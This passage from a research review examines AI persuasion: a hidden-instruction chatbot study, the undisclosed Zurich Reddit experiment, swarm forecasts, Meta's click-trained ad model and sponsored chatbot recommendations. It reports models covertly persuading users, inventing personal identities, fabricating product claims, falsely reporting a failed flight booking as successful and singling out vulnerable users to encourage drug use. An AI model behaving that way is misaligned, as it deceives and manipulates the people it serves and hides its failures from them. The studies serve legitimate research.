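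*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused too much on how persuasive a message is and too little on how many people it reaches. One message may reach a thousand times as many people as another, but it is rarely even twice as persuasive. The covert propaganda networks exposed so far have struggled to find an audience.

### What a persuaded voter costs

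In 2025 Chen and colleagues put a price on this difficulty. They estimated what it costs to gain one supporter by dividing the cost of reaching someone by the probability of persuading them:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached / share of those people persuaded

The study started from the effect that remained after about a month, which was 5 percentage points for both the video and the chatbot. Because the video's figure came from people paid to watch all of it carefully, the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would survive if the video were a YouTube advertisement that viewers couldn't skip. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%.

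The researchers used the lowest answer, so the share persuaded was 5% × 1%, or 0.05%. Campaign professionals told them that 1,000 views cost about $50, or $0.05 each. Dividing $0.05 by 0.05% gives a cost of about $100 per persuaded voter.

To estimate the chatbot's cost, the researchers spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat with it, and 55 people typed at least one message. Including about 5 cents of computing per conversation, that comes to $3.68 per person. They also tried offering people a dollar, and calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific.

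| Method | Cost per person reached | Share persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement and $1 | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because the calculation cuts the video's effect by 99% and leaves the chatbot's unchanged. Treating them differently is partly justified, since someone who types to a chatbot is at least paying attention. But the researchers acknowledge that people who reached the chatbot through Meta seemed less willing to engage than the Prolific participants whose opinions they had measured. They also counted anyone who sent even one message, although the median participant in the experiments took four turns.

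The result depends almost entirely on that 1%. If f is the share of its experimental effect that the video keeps, its cost per persuaded voter is:

$0.05 / (0.05 × f) = $1 / f

If the video keeps 1% of its effect, this cost is $100, but at the experts' median of 14% it is about $7. The video is cheaper than the cheapest chatbot if it keeps a little over 2% of its effect. Applying the 14% to the chatbots as well would raise their cost to between about $340 and $530. A chatbot 50% more persuasive than the video, like the models in the later immigration experiment, would lower the cheapest chatbot cost only from $48 to about $32.

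It was also hard to reach many people with chatbots. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, and a chatbot that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. The Meta advertisement that offered a dollar appeared to 8,253 people, and 73 of them typed at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people, which would gain 21,000 votes if the video kept 1% of its effect and nearly 300,000 if it kept 14%.

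These prices are rough because they date from 2025 and rest on two very small advertising trials, but paying strangers to talk politics with a chatbot doesn't appear to be good value.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to buy anyone's attention. It could try to persuade millions of users without their knowledge by changing the hidden instructions that guide the chatbot's replies. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this kind of covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using their own chatbot, which worked much like ChatGPT.

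They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks in which participants got used to the chatbot, the researchers divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- One group used a chatbot with instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was to do so only when the subject came up naturally and wouldn't arouse suspicion.
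- Another used an ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The third also used an ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers chose basic income because few people have fixed opinions about it and it fits into everyday talk about jobs, money and AI. They also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, only a third of the first group had encountered the subject after five weeks. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested questions about money to the app, which raised the share to 60% by the end. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of its conversations.

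Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.49. The hidden persuasion shifted about 1 person in 100 on whether they supported a payment of $1,500 a month, compared with 21 in 100 for the open conversation. The 95% interval for the 1-in-100 figure is −1.6 to 3.7, so the hidden persuasion may have had no effect on support.

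Low exposure explains only part of the difference. The hidden-persuasion chatbot raised the share of people who heard an argument against their view by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, its effect on them was 0.09 points on the scale, about twice the average but less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

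Sentences that mentioned basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a conversation with hidden persuasion, compared with 212 in the open one. Many people had also encountered the hidden arguments days or weeks before the final survey, while the open conversation had only just ended. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, hidden persuasion had about three times its overall effect, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

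Participants who used the persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to think that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users would presumably lose more of them, and outsiders could detect the attempt by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

This is much better evidence about everyday use than a paid survey, but a determined company could do more than the researchers did. They gave the model restrained instructions and didn't train it to persuade. A company also has far more users. If 50 million voters used such a chatbot as heavily as these participants did, a shift of 1 in 100 would be half a million people. The interval leaves open whether there was a shift of that size.

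### When voters ask the chatbot

The objection about exposure is weaker when people raise politics themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT before the November midterm elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Democratic voter asked Claude how to help stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor of Los Angeles. Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than council member Nithya Raman.

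Such voters are still a minority. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults in October 2026. It found that 8% of adults, or roughly 20 million people, were using chatbots for information about the elections. The figure was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older ones, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Of those who used chatbots this way, 76% wanted to know candidates' positions, 71% were checking something they had heard, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for.

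More people had expected to ask chatbots about politics than did. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% planned to get political information from chatbots. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found in April that 63% of adults were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate.

This use looks even rarer in records of what people type. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, in which about 0.5% concerned elections or voting and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These figures don't contradict the survey, because someone who has hundreds of conversations a year with a chatbot may ask about an election only once. In the experiments, one conversation was enough to change some people's minds.

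The larger gap in the argument is that the chatbots in those experiments were instructed to persuade, whereas the ones voters consult are supposed to inform. But McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots have got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might also select information that reinforces a voter's existing views, leaving the voter more confident but no better informed.

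A smaller test by Velez and colleagues more closely resembles a company secretly slanting its chatbot's answers. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to present social media either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparisons between different scales, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The open conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.36, and eight weeks of passing mentions moved them by 0.03. Hidden persuasion therefore worked much better when users had come to talk about the subject than when the chatbot mentioned it in passing.

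People who ask chatbots about politics tend to follow it closely, and their views are usually the hardest to change. But several voters told NPR they used chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar local candidates has few existing opinions and may not hear from anyone else trying to persuade them, so a slanted answer could matter more in such a race than in a presidential election.

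## The undercover experiment on Reddit

Velez and colleagues found that a hidden persuader gets few chances to change someone's mind in everyday chat. On r/changemyview, a forum with almost four million users on the discussion site Reddit, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted comments there written by language models, without telling the users or moderators. They have never published the study or their names. The results come from a short draft they shared with the moderators, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

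### What a delta records

When a comment changes a user's view, even partly, the user replies with the Greek letter delta (Δ), the mathematical symbol for change. Direct replies to the original post have to challenge some part of the view it presents, so their writers are at least supposed to be trying to persuade.

Deltas are valuable to researchers because people usually leave no public record when they change their minds. Unlike an upvote, a delta usually comes from the person who held the opinion, and it identifies the comment that persuaded them. Years of deltas form a large, free record of which arguments worked. OpenAI has used discussions from the forum to test how persuasive its models are, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

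People can award a delta without switching sides, though. In an example from the draft, someone argues that teachers of subjects with staff shortages should earn more. One commenter objects that this would cause resentment between colleagues, and gets a delta for raising factors the poster had ignored. Another gets one for suggesting higher pay for all teachers. The poster may still think that physics teachers should earn more than English teachers.

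### Three kinds of reply

The researchers' system worked as follows:

1. A model screened out posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The system assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions.
3. Language models wrote 16 possible replies.
4. Another model judged the replies in pairs, in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
5. One of the accounts posted the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes. The researchers say that one of them checked every comment.

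In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also saw the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on comments that had earned deltas. They wanted it to pick up the forum's writing style and implicit norms.

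| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Fine-tuned on the forum | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The Decoder reported a total of 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas, or one delta for every 13 comments. This rate is lower than the three in the table, presumably because the total includes follow-up replies and comments on posts that were later deleted. According to the draft, the accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only the 478 that were not deleted.

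Personalised replies did 1.2 points better than generic ones. This difference could easily be due to chance, and it fits the small effect of personalisation in the British experiments.

### Why fitting in didn't help

The fine-tuned model is the most direct test here of whether a model can learn a community's unwritten standards from its marks of approval and use them. It earned deltas about half as often as the generic models. If each condition had about 160 posts, the true gap could be from half a percentage point to 15 points, so the gap is probably real but may be small.

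But the conditions differed in the models used as well as in style. A mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the generic and personalised replies, while a single model wrote all the fine-tuned ones. Drafts from three models probably varied more, which gave the judge in the tournament more to choose from. The forum's moderators similarly objected that using several models made it unclear whether the findings were sound (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*).

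The training method may also have been at fault. The model learned only from comments that had won deltas, so it could not learn what distinguished them from comments that had failed. A comment might have won because the poster was already wavering. The British researchers had also been disappointed by imitation, and got better results from a reward model trained on both successes and failures.

The draft also does not report whether the fine-tuned replies sounded like the forum's own comments. The model could have learned the style perfectly, but matching the style may do little to persuade people.

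*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) gives some support to that last possibility. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label 1,532 of the AI comments, which Reddit had let the moderators release. About 75% cited outside sources such as research or laws, and 93% disagreed with or corrected the other person. Earlier studies of human arguments on the forum found that most made no appeal to authority, and that agreement and disagreement were about equally common. The AI accounts therefore argued differently from the forum's human users, yet earned deltas at several times the human rate. The released comments aren't marked by experimental condition, so the fine-tuned replies may have been closer to the human pattern.

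### Weighing the deltas

Random assignment supports the comparison between the three conditions, but not the comparison with humans. The human figure covers everyone who answered a post directly, including people who quickly wrote one sentence, while each AI comment had been picked over 15 others. The draft partly deals with this by ranking the AI against individual users. Generic replies did better than 96% of "experts", people who had previously earned at least 30 deltas, and fine-tuned replies did better than 75%.

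A more troubling problem is that the researchers excluded 55% of the posts they had commented on because those posts had been deleted. The forum's moderators remove posts when the poster seems unwilling to reconsider, so the remaining posters may have been unusually open to persuasion. It is unclear from the draft whether the figure for humans also excludes deleted posts.

Some of the accounts the AI argued with may also have been automated. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) points out that the researchers didn't control for bots or trolls and may have measured how well language models persuade one another. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) notes that other commenters may have been using AI to sharpen their arguments. A delta from a bot isn't evidence of persuasion, but if the human commenters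 had help from AI, the experiment's AI had a larger advantage over unaided people than it appeared to.

Even a sincere delta is partly a courtesy, because people award it in public, in a forum whose members come to show that they can change their minds, and they lose nothing by doing so. Nobody asked the posters what they thought a month later. In the British experiments, more than half of the effect had disappeared within a month.

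The accounts also lied about who they were, which is manipulation whether or not it worked. One claimed to be a male victim of statutory rape, another a trauma counsellor and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed some social, professional or personal identity. They didn't test whether those comments earned more deltas, but a first-hand story is hard to argue with and rude to doubt, so the claims probably helped. The deltas therefore measure the combined effect of the model's arguments and invented testimony, though a person could tell the same lies.

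The researchers withdrew the draft from public view and decided not to publish it, so peer reviewers are unlikely to examine the results. The results are good evidence that AI comments could win approval on a debate forum without users noticing anything odd, but weak evidence of how much better than people the models were. The draft nevertheless says that its personalised replies were approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI, which is a strong claim to base on 478 forum posts.

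### The complaint

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had finished. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify breaking it. They argued that telling people would have ruined the test, because a propagandist wouldn't tell them either.

The moderators filed a complaint with the university and asked it to apologise, review how it had approved the study, and advise against publication. They also said that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments approved by the ethics committee to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting the committee. On 26 April they told the forum's users about the experiment. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics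 she had seen.

The university at first defended the work, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and the insights too important to suppress, though it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that, after the public reaction, the university told the outlet its ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding. The committee now plans stricter reviews, and the researchers have permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

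Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", said the company was preparing legal demands, and announced a ban on all the accounts involved.

404 Media also published part of the instructions for the model that profiled users. These instructions falsely stated that the participants had given informed consent, and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy.

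Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum's users would still trust that they were talking to people. People who learn that some of the strangers they confided in were programs have reason to doubt the rest, and this harm doesn't depend on how many deltas the accounts earned.

### Whether people can spot the machine

According to the draft, no user suggested that AI had written the comments. Experiments based on the Turing test help explain why. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

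Jones and Bergen ran this test in 2025 with five-minute conversations. When they told GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person familiar with internet slang, judges picked it over the actual human in 73% of games. Without the character, judges picked it in only 36%, so much of its success came from the instructions. The version published in 2026 also covers 15-minute conversations, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*.

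*Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier and much larger game in which people did somewhat better. More than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. When their partner was a model, they guessed correctly 60% of the time.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish to be harder for a model because there is less Finnish text to learn from and spoken Finnish is very different from formal written Finnish. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions for passing as a Finn. In 36 games, judges ended up right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy when they make a choice could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

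In 23 rounds, a judge gave colloquial Finnish as a reason for thinking a participant was human. Only two of those judgements were correct and 15 were wrong, because the model was usually the one using slang. A community's informal language used to be good evidence of membership, since outsiders rarely mastered it. Models can now use it too, and the judges who relied on it did worse than if they had guessed.

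Other clues still help people detect language models a little. Judges who asked about memories and tastes, or probed for the models' known weaknesses, were right more often than wrong. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't discuss fear or training convincingly. People also detected models more often in speech, correctly classifying 73% of spoken dialogues in *Human or Machine?* (2026).

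These judges all knew a machine might be present and were trying to find it. Forum users reading about teachers' pay are likely to notice less. A platform has other evidence, such as how an account behaves and where it logs in from. Alpert and Adams report that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers disclosed, leaving 13 for the moderators to deal with.

### The forecast of AI swarms

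The Zurich accounts worked separately. In a January 2026 *Science* paper, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned about coordinated groups of AI personas, which they call swarms. The personas have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal, vary what they write and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. A swarm could join a community, learn how its members talk, and make a fringe opinion look like the majority view. It could also fill the web with text that later models would learn from. The researchers recommend continuous monitoring for suspicious coordination and ways for people to prove that they are human without revealing who they are.

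This is a forecast of what such systems could do. The Zurich experiment supports one part of it, since programs joined a community and users accepted them. The experiment didn't test the main mechanism, because the accounts never posed as a group of users who agreed with one another. Their task was also easier than a propagandist's, because the posters had asked for opposing arguments.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had already made the main case against such fears in 2023. They argued that misleading content is already plentiful and that most people see little of it because they don't want it, so producing more would change little. The poor reach of the networks exposed so far fits this argument. But the argument applies better to fake news sites than to a swarm of fake accounts that joins an existing forum, because the swarm doesn't have to build an audience and its astroturfing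 would reach people who never went looking for its opinions.

A swarm would still have to keep its accounts from being banned, and coordinated accounts give a platform more to detect than a single account does. But platforms may not look hard. According to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), Reddit asks for proof that a person is behind an account only when it already suspects otherwise.

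## Advertising text trained on clicks, and what else such training teaches

Deltas are a useful record of persuasion, but a forum produces relatively few of them. Advertising platforms have a far larger record of how people respond to text, because they log every click. Meta, which owns Facebook, has used its record to train AdLlama, a language model that writes advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model and a test of it on tens of thousands of advertisers. All of the researchers work for Meta or used to.

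### How clicks trained Meta's ad writer

Advertisers on Facebook can use a tool called Text Generation. They type a message, such as an invitation to visit a bookshop, and a language model suggests other wordings. They can ignore the suggestions, edit them, or choose up to five versions to run. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

The tool's first models learned by imitation. Meta took a small version of Llama 2 Chat, an open model that is now long obsolete, and trained it on advertisements that a larger model or hired writers had reworded, for example to make them shorter or turn them into a question. To build AdLlama, the researchers trained the better of these imitation models further:

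1. They collected past advertisements that had run with several human-written texts but the same picture, title and target audience.
2. They paired up the texts for each advertisement and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner. This rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the text appeared.
3. They trained a reward model on the pairs, using the same kind of formula that turns people's choices between two chatbot replies into scores.
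4. The language model wrote new advertisements, the reward model scored them, and training made text like the high-scoring examples more likely.

In the last step, training maximised this quantity:

R − β × drift − α × length

R is the reward model's score, and drift measures how far the model has moved from its earlier way of writing. The numbers β and α set the size of the two penalties. The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write advertisements that were too long.

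They also tried a reward model that predicted each text's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at predicting which of two similar texts would do better. Comparing texts in pairs also rules out an attractive picture as the reason one text beat the other. Meta's delivery system may still have shown the two texts to different kinds of people, so the winner wasn't necessarily better written.

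### Two more clicks in a thousand

The live test ran for ten weeks, from 16 February to 25 April 2024. Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model it was built on, and they created about 640,000 versions of their advertisements. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%, or two more clicks for every 1,000 times an advertisement appeared. Jiang and colleagues' standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 13% for the relative gain, so AdLlama probably helped, but perhaps only slightly.

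Some of the gain may have come from running more versions of the advertisements rather than from better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama ran an average of 19.9 versions, compared with 16.8 for the others, although they created no more advertisements overall. Because the delivery system favours the best version, more versions could raise the number of clicks even if they were no better than before.

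The test shows that a model can learn something from clicks that it didn't learn from imitation. Imitation had also achieved little in the British experiments. The test doesn't show that AdLlama writes better than people, because both groups of advertisers had an AI tool.

Someone who clicks on an ad may still leave the advertiser's page without buying anything or thinking any better of the product. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a reliable signal. AdLlama is therefore good evidence that a model can learn which wording gets clicks, but not that it can change what people believe.

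But Meta already has an audience, whereas political chatbots are so expensive because they have to attract one. At the rate in this test, a billion views would produce about two million extra clicks.

### Advertising comes to chatbots

Companies now also sell ads in chatbots and other AI products. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google began showing ads on desktop computers in AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, in May 2025, and had extended them to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that its advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers then grew from 20,000 to more than 100,000 in about two months. The ads reached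 89 countries in October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how OpenAI chooses which advertisements to show. A language model uses several turns of the conversation to work out what the user wants, and advertisers compete for the space in an auction. Someone who mentions a leaking roof and later asks about loans might therefore see a different advertisement from someone who asks only about loans. This is a commercial use of the skill that pragmatics tests measure, since the model has to infer a need the user may not have stated.

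Many users also ask for recommendations outright. These requests made up about 2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025, according to a study cited in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026). ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so even 2% is a large number of conversations in which the model has an opportunity to influence what someone buys.

When OpenAI announced its plans in January, it promised to label advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) describes a format that shows product pictures with a "Learn more" button while ChatGPT generates an image. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of a more ambitious format, Sponsored Agents, which lets someone who clicks on an advertisement start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. The agent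 would presumably promote the interests of the company paying for it, though the user has at least chosen to talk to it.

### Choosing a book with a biased assistant

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how much it matters whether a chatbot argues for sponsored products or only displays them. In the experiment, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The researchers chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were on average no better or worse than the rest. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and the others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

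Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. The last column gives the share of the books each participant named that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Those who had noticed nothing count as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
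| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them but hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book, so putting those books first made little difference, even in a chatbot. The large effect came from instructing the chatbot to persuade. If OpenAI keeps its promise, advertising in ChatGPT should work more like the neutral chatbot, though a sponsored agent could work more like the persuasive one.

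Labels reduced the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points. Given the standard errors, the true change could be anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1, so labels may help somewhat. They didn't cancel the effect, even though the researchers had also warned people that the chatbot would promote some products.

The models rarely lied. They wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others and praised it in superlatives. They also added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Conversations with more of these caveats and flat descriptions were the most likely to end with the choice of a sponsored book, but the researchers didn't vary the techniques independently, so they can't be sure of the cause. A flat description persuades the way "Alex sang a song" does in the talent-show example. The reader expects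 a helpful adviser to mention a book's strengths, and concludes that the book has none if the adviser doesn't mention any.

In the political experiments, models did well by supplying many facts, but here the descriptions of sponsored books were less analytical than those of the other books. Someone choosing a novel has few facts to weigh and usually no firm opinion to defend, which probably explains both this difference and the size of the effect.

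Participants also had little at stake. When the researchers offered them a dollar instead of the book they had chosen, nearly two thirds took the dollar, although the books cost $7.40 on average. The researchers had also asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. Someone buying a laptop would have more reason to look it up and would be free to do so.

Participants who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as everyone else, so they didn't seem to regret the choice. After learning about the sponsorship, about 5 in 100 of them switched to the dollar, compared with about 1 in 100 of those who had used the search engine, so people apparently minded the persuasion more than the book.

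Users can sometimes undo the bias. In an earlier study, most of 23 models, when gently nudged by their instructions, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* builds on that study, and the most effective countermeasure it tested was a short request from the user, which made ten open models recommend the sponsored option 47 times less often on average. But users have to suspect a problem before they think to ask, and only 22% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot in the book experiment noticed any bias.

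### Invented selling points

The models in these shopping experiments promoted products because someone had told them to. Training models on people's reactions could lead them to promote products dishonestly without being told to. Jiang and colleagues suggest that future versions of AdLlama might balance clicks against creativity, tone and variety, but they don't mention accuracy.

Suppose that 2% of a model's drafts contain an invented selling point, and that a draft with an invention beats one without 60% of the time. If engineers have the model write drafts in pairs and train it on the winners, about 2.4% of the training examples will contain inventions. The trained model will tend to invent slightly more often, and another round of training can raise the rate again. This can happen without anyone intending it if the engineers reward sales without checking the claims.

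El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for this effect in two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The title refers to a 2014 essay in which the god Moloch stands for competition that makes people sacrifice what they value. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from product descriptions, campaign statements for congressional candidates from their biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

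For each item, the model wrote two versions of a message. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different life stories, who each chose a version and gave reasons. The researchers trained the model on the winning versions and, in one of their two methods, also trained it to predict the simulated audience's reasons. They then used GPT-4o to compare the model's messages about 1,024 new items with the source material.

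This table gives the results of the method that used the audience's reasons. The win rate is how often the trained model beat its original version, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and problem | Qwen's win rate | Qwen's messages with the problem | Llama's win rate | Llama's messages with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
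| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

One pitch was for a protective sports watch case. The product description didn't give the case's material, and the original model didn't mention it. After training on the winning pitches alone, the model mentioned "high-quality materials". The version also trained on the audience's reasons described the case as soft, flexible silicone. American law prohibits deceptive sales claims, so a company could face legal trouble over a detail its model made up.

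Unwanted behavior increased after training in nine of the table's ten comparisons, but some of the increases are tiny. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation reported in the abstract is Qwen's increase from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from about 23 pitches to 27. The abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method. Llama's social media posts became more accurate after training. Populist rhetoric also isn't necessarily dishonest, since a candidate may mean it.

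The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with people described by age, sex, education, income and location instead of by life stories, misrepresentation and populism rose again, by an average of 18% and 19% in relative terms. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

In one check, real people compared sales pitches from the trained Llama with pitches from the original and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, which is close to the simulated result. False claims can explain little of this improvement. GPT-4o flagged false claims in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, and even if all of those had won, they would have raised a 50% win rate by at most 1.3 points. The rest of the improvement must have come from pitches that were more appealing without being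 false, unless GPT-4o missed a great many falsehoods.

A company that checked the pitches and discarded the false ones would therefore lose hardly any sales, at least with these models. The danger is that, if false pitches sell just as well as true ones, the company has little reason to check.

### Learning which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues found more serious deception in an earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that is now obsolete, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one scenario, the user asks the model to book a flight, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the error and tends to give a bad rating if told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

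In another scenario, users told the model about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Some gave good ratings when it encouraged them to give in, while others preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Anyone testing the model with ordinary users would probably have missed the problem.

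The model could tell the two groups apart because the researchers had another model write hints into each user's background. Some hints suggested that the user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and others suggested that the user made their own decisions. Real people may give fewer clues.

Williams and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding examples of safe behaviour to the training. The model then did better on safety tests but was almost as harmful as before. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

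Something similar happened with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the training that kept flattery in check. The incident confirms that training on users' approval can go wrong, even at a large company that tests its models. But the model flattered people indiscriminately and they quickly noticed, so the incident isn't evidence that a model will learn to pick out vulnerable users.

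Both training studies used programs in place of people. A simulated customer never receives the watch case, so it can't discover that the case isn't silicone, send it back or leave a bad review. Simulated voters don't hear from the other candidate. El and Zou point out that real users know things about the world and might punish fabrication. But people who scroll past hundreds of posts a day may check less carefully than a program that has to give reasons for its choice. Neither study shows whether training on real people's choices makes a model more deceptive. Meta could find out by comparing the accuracy of AdLlama's advertisements with that of the imitation model's.

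### Manipulation tests with human participants

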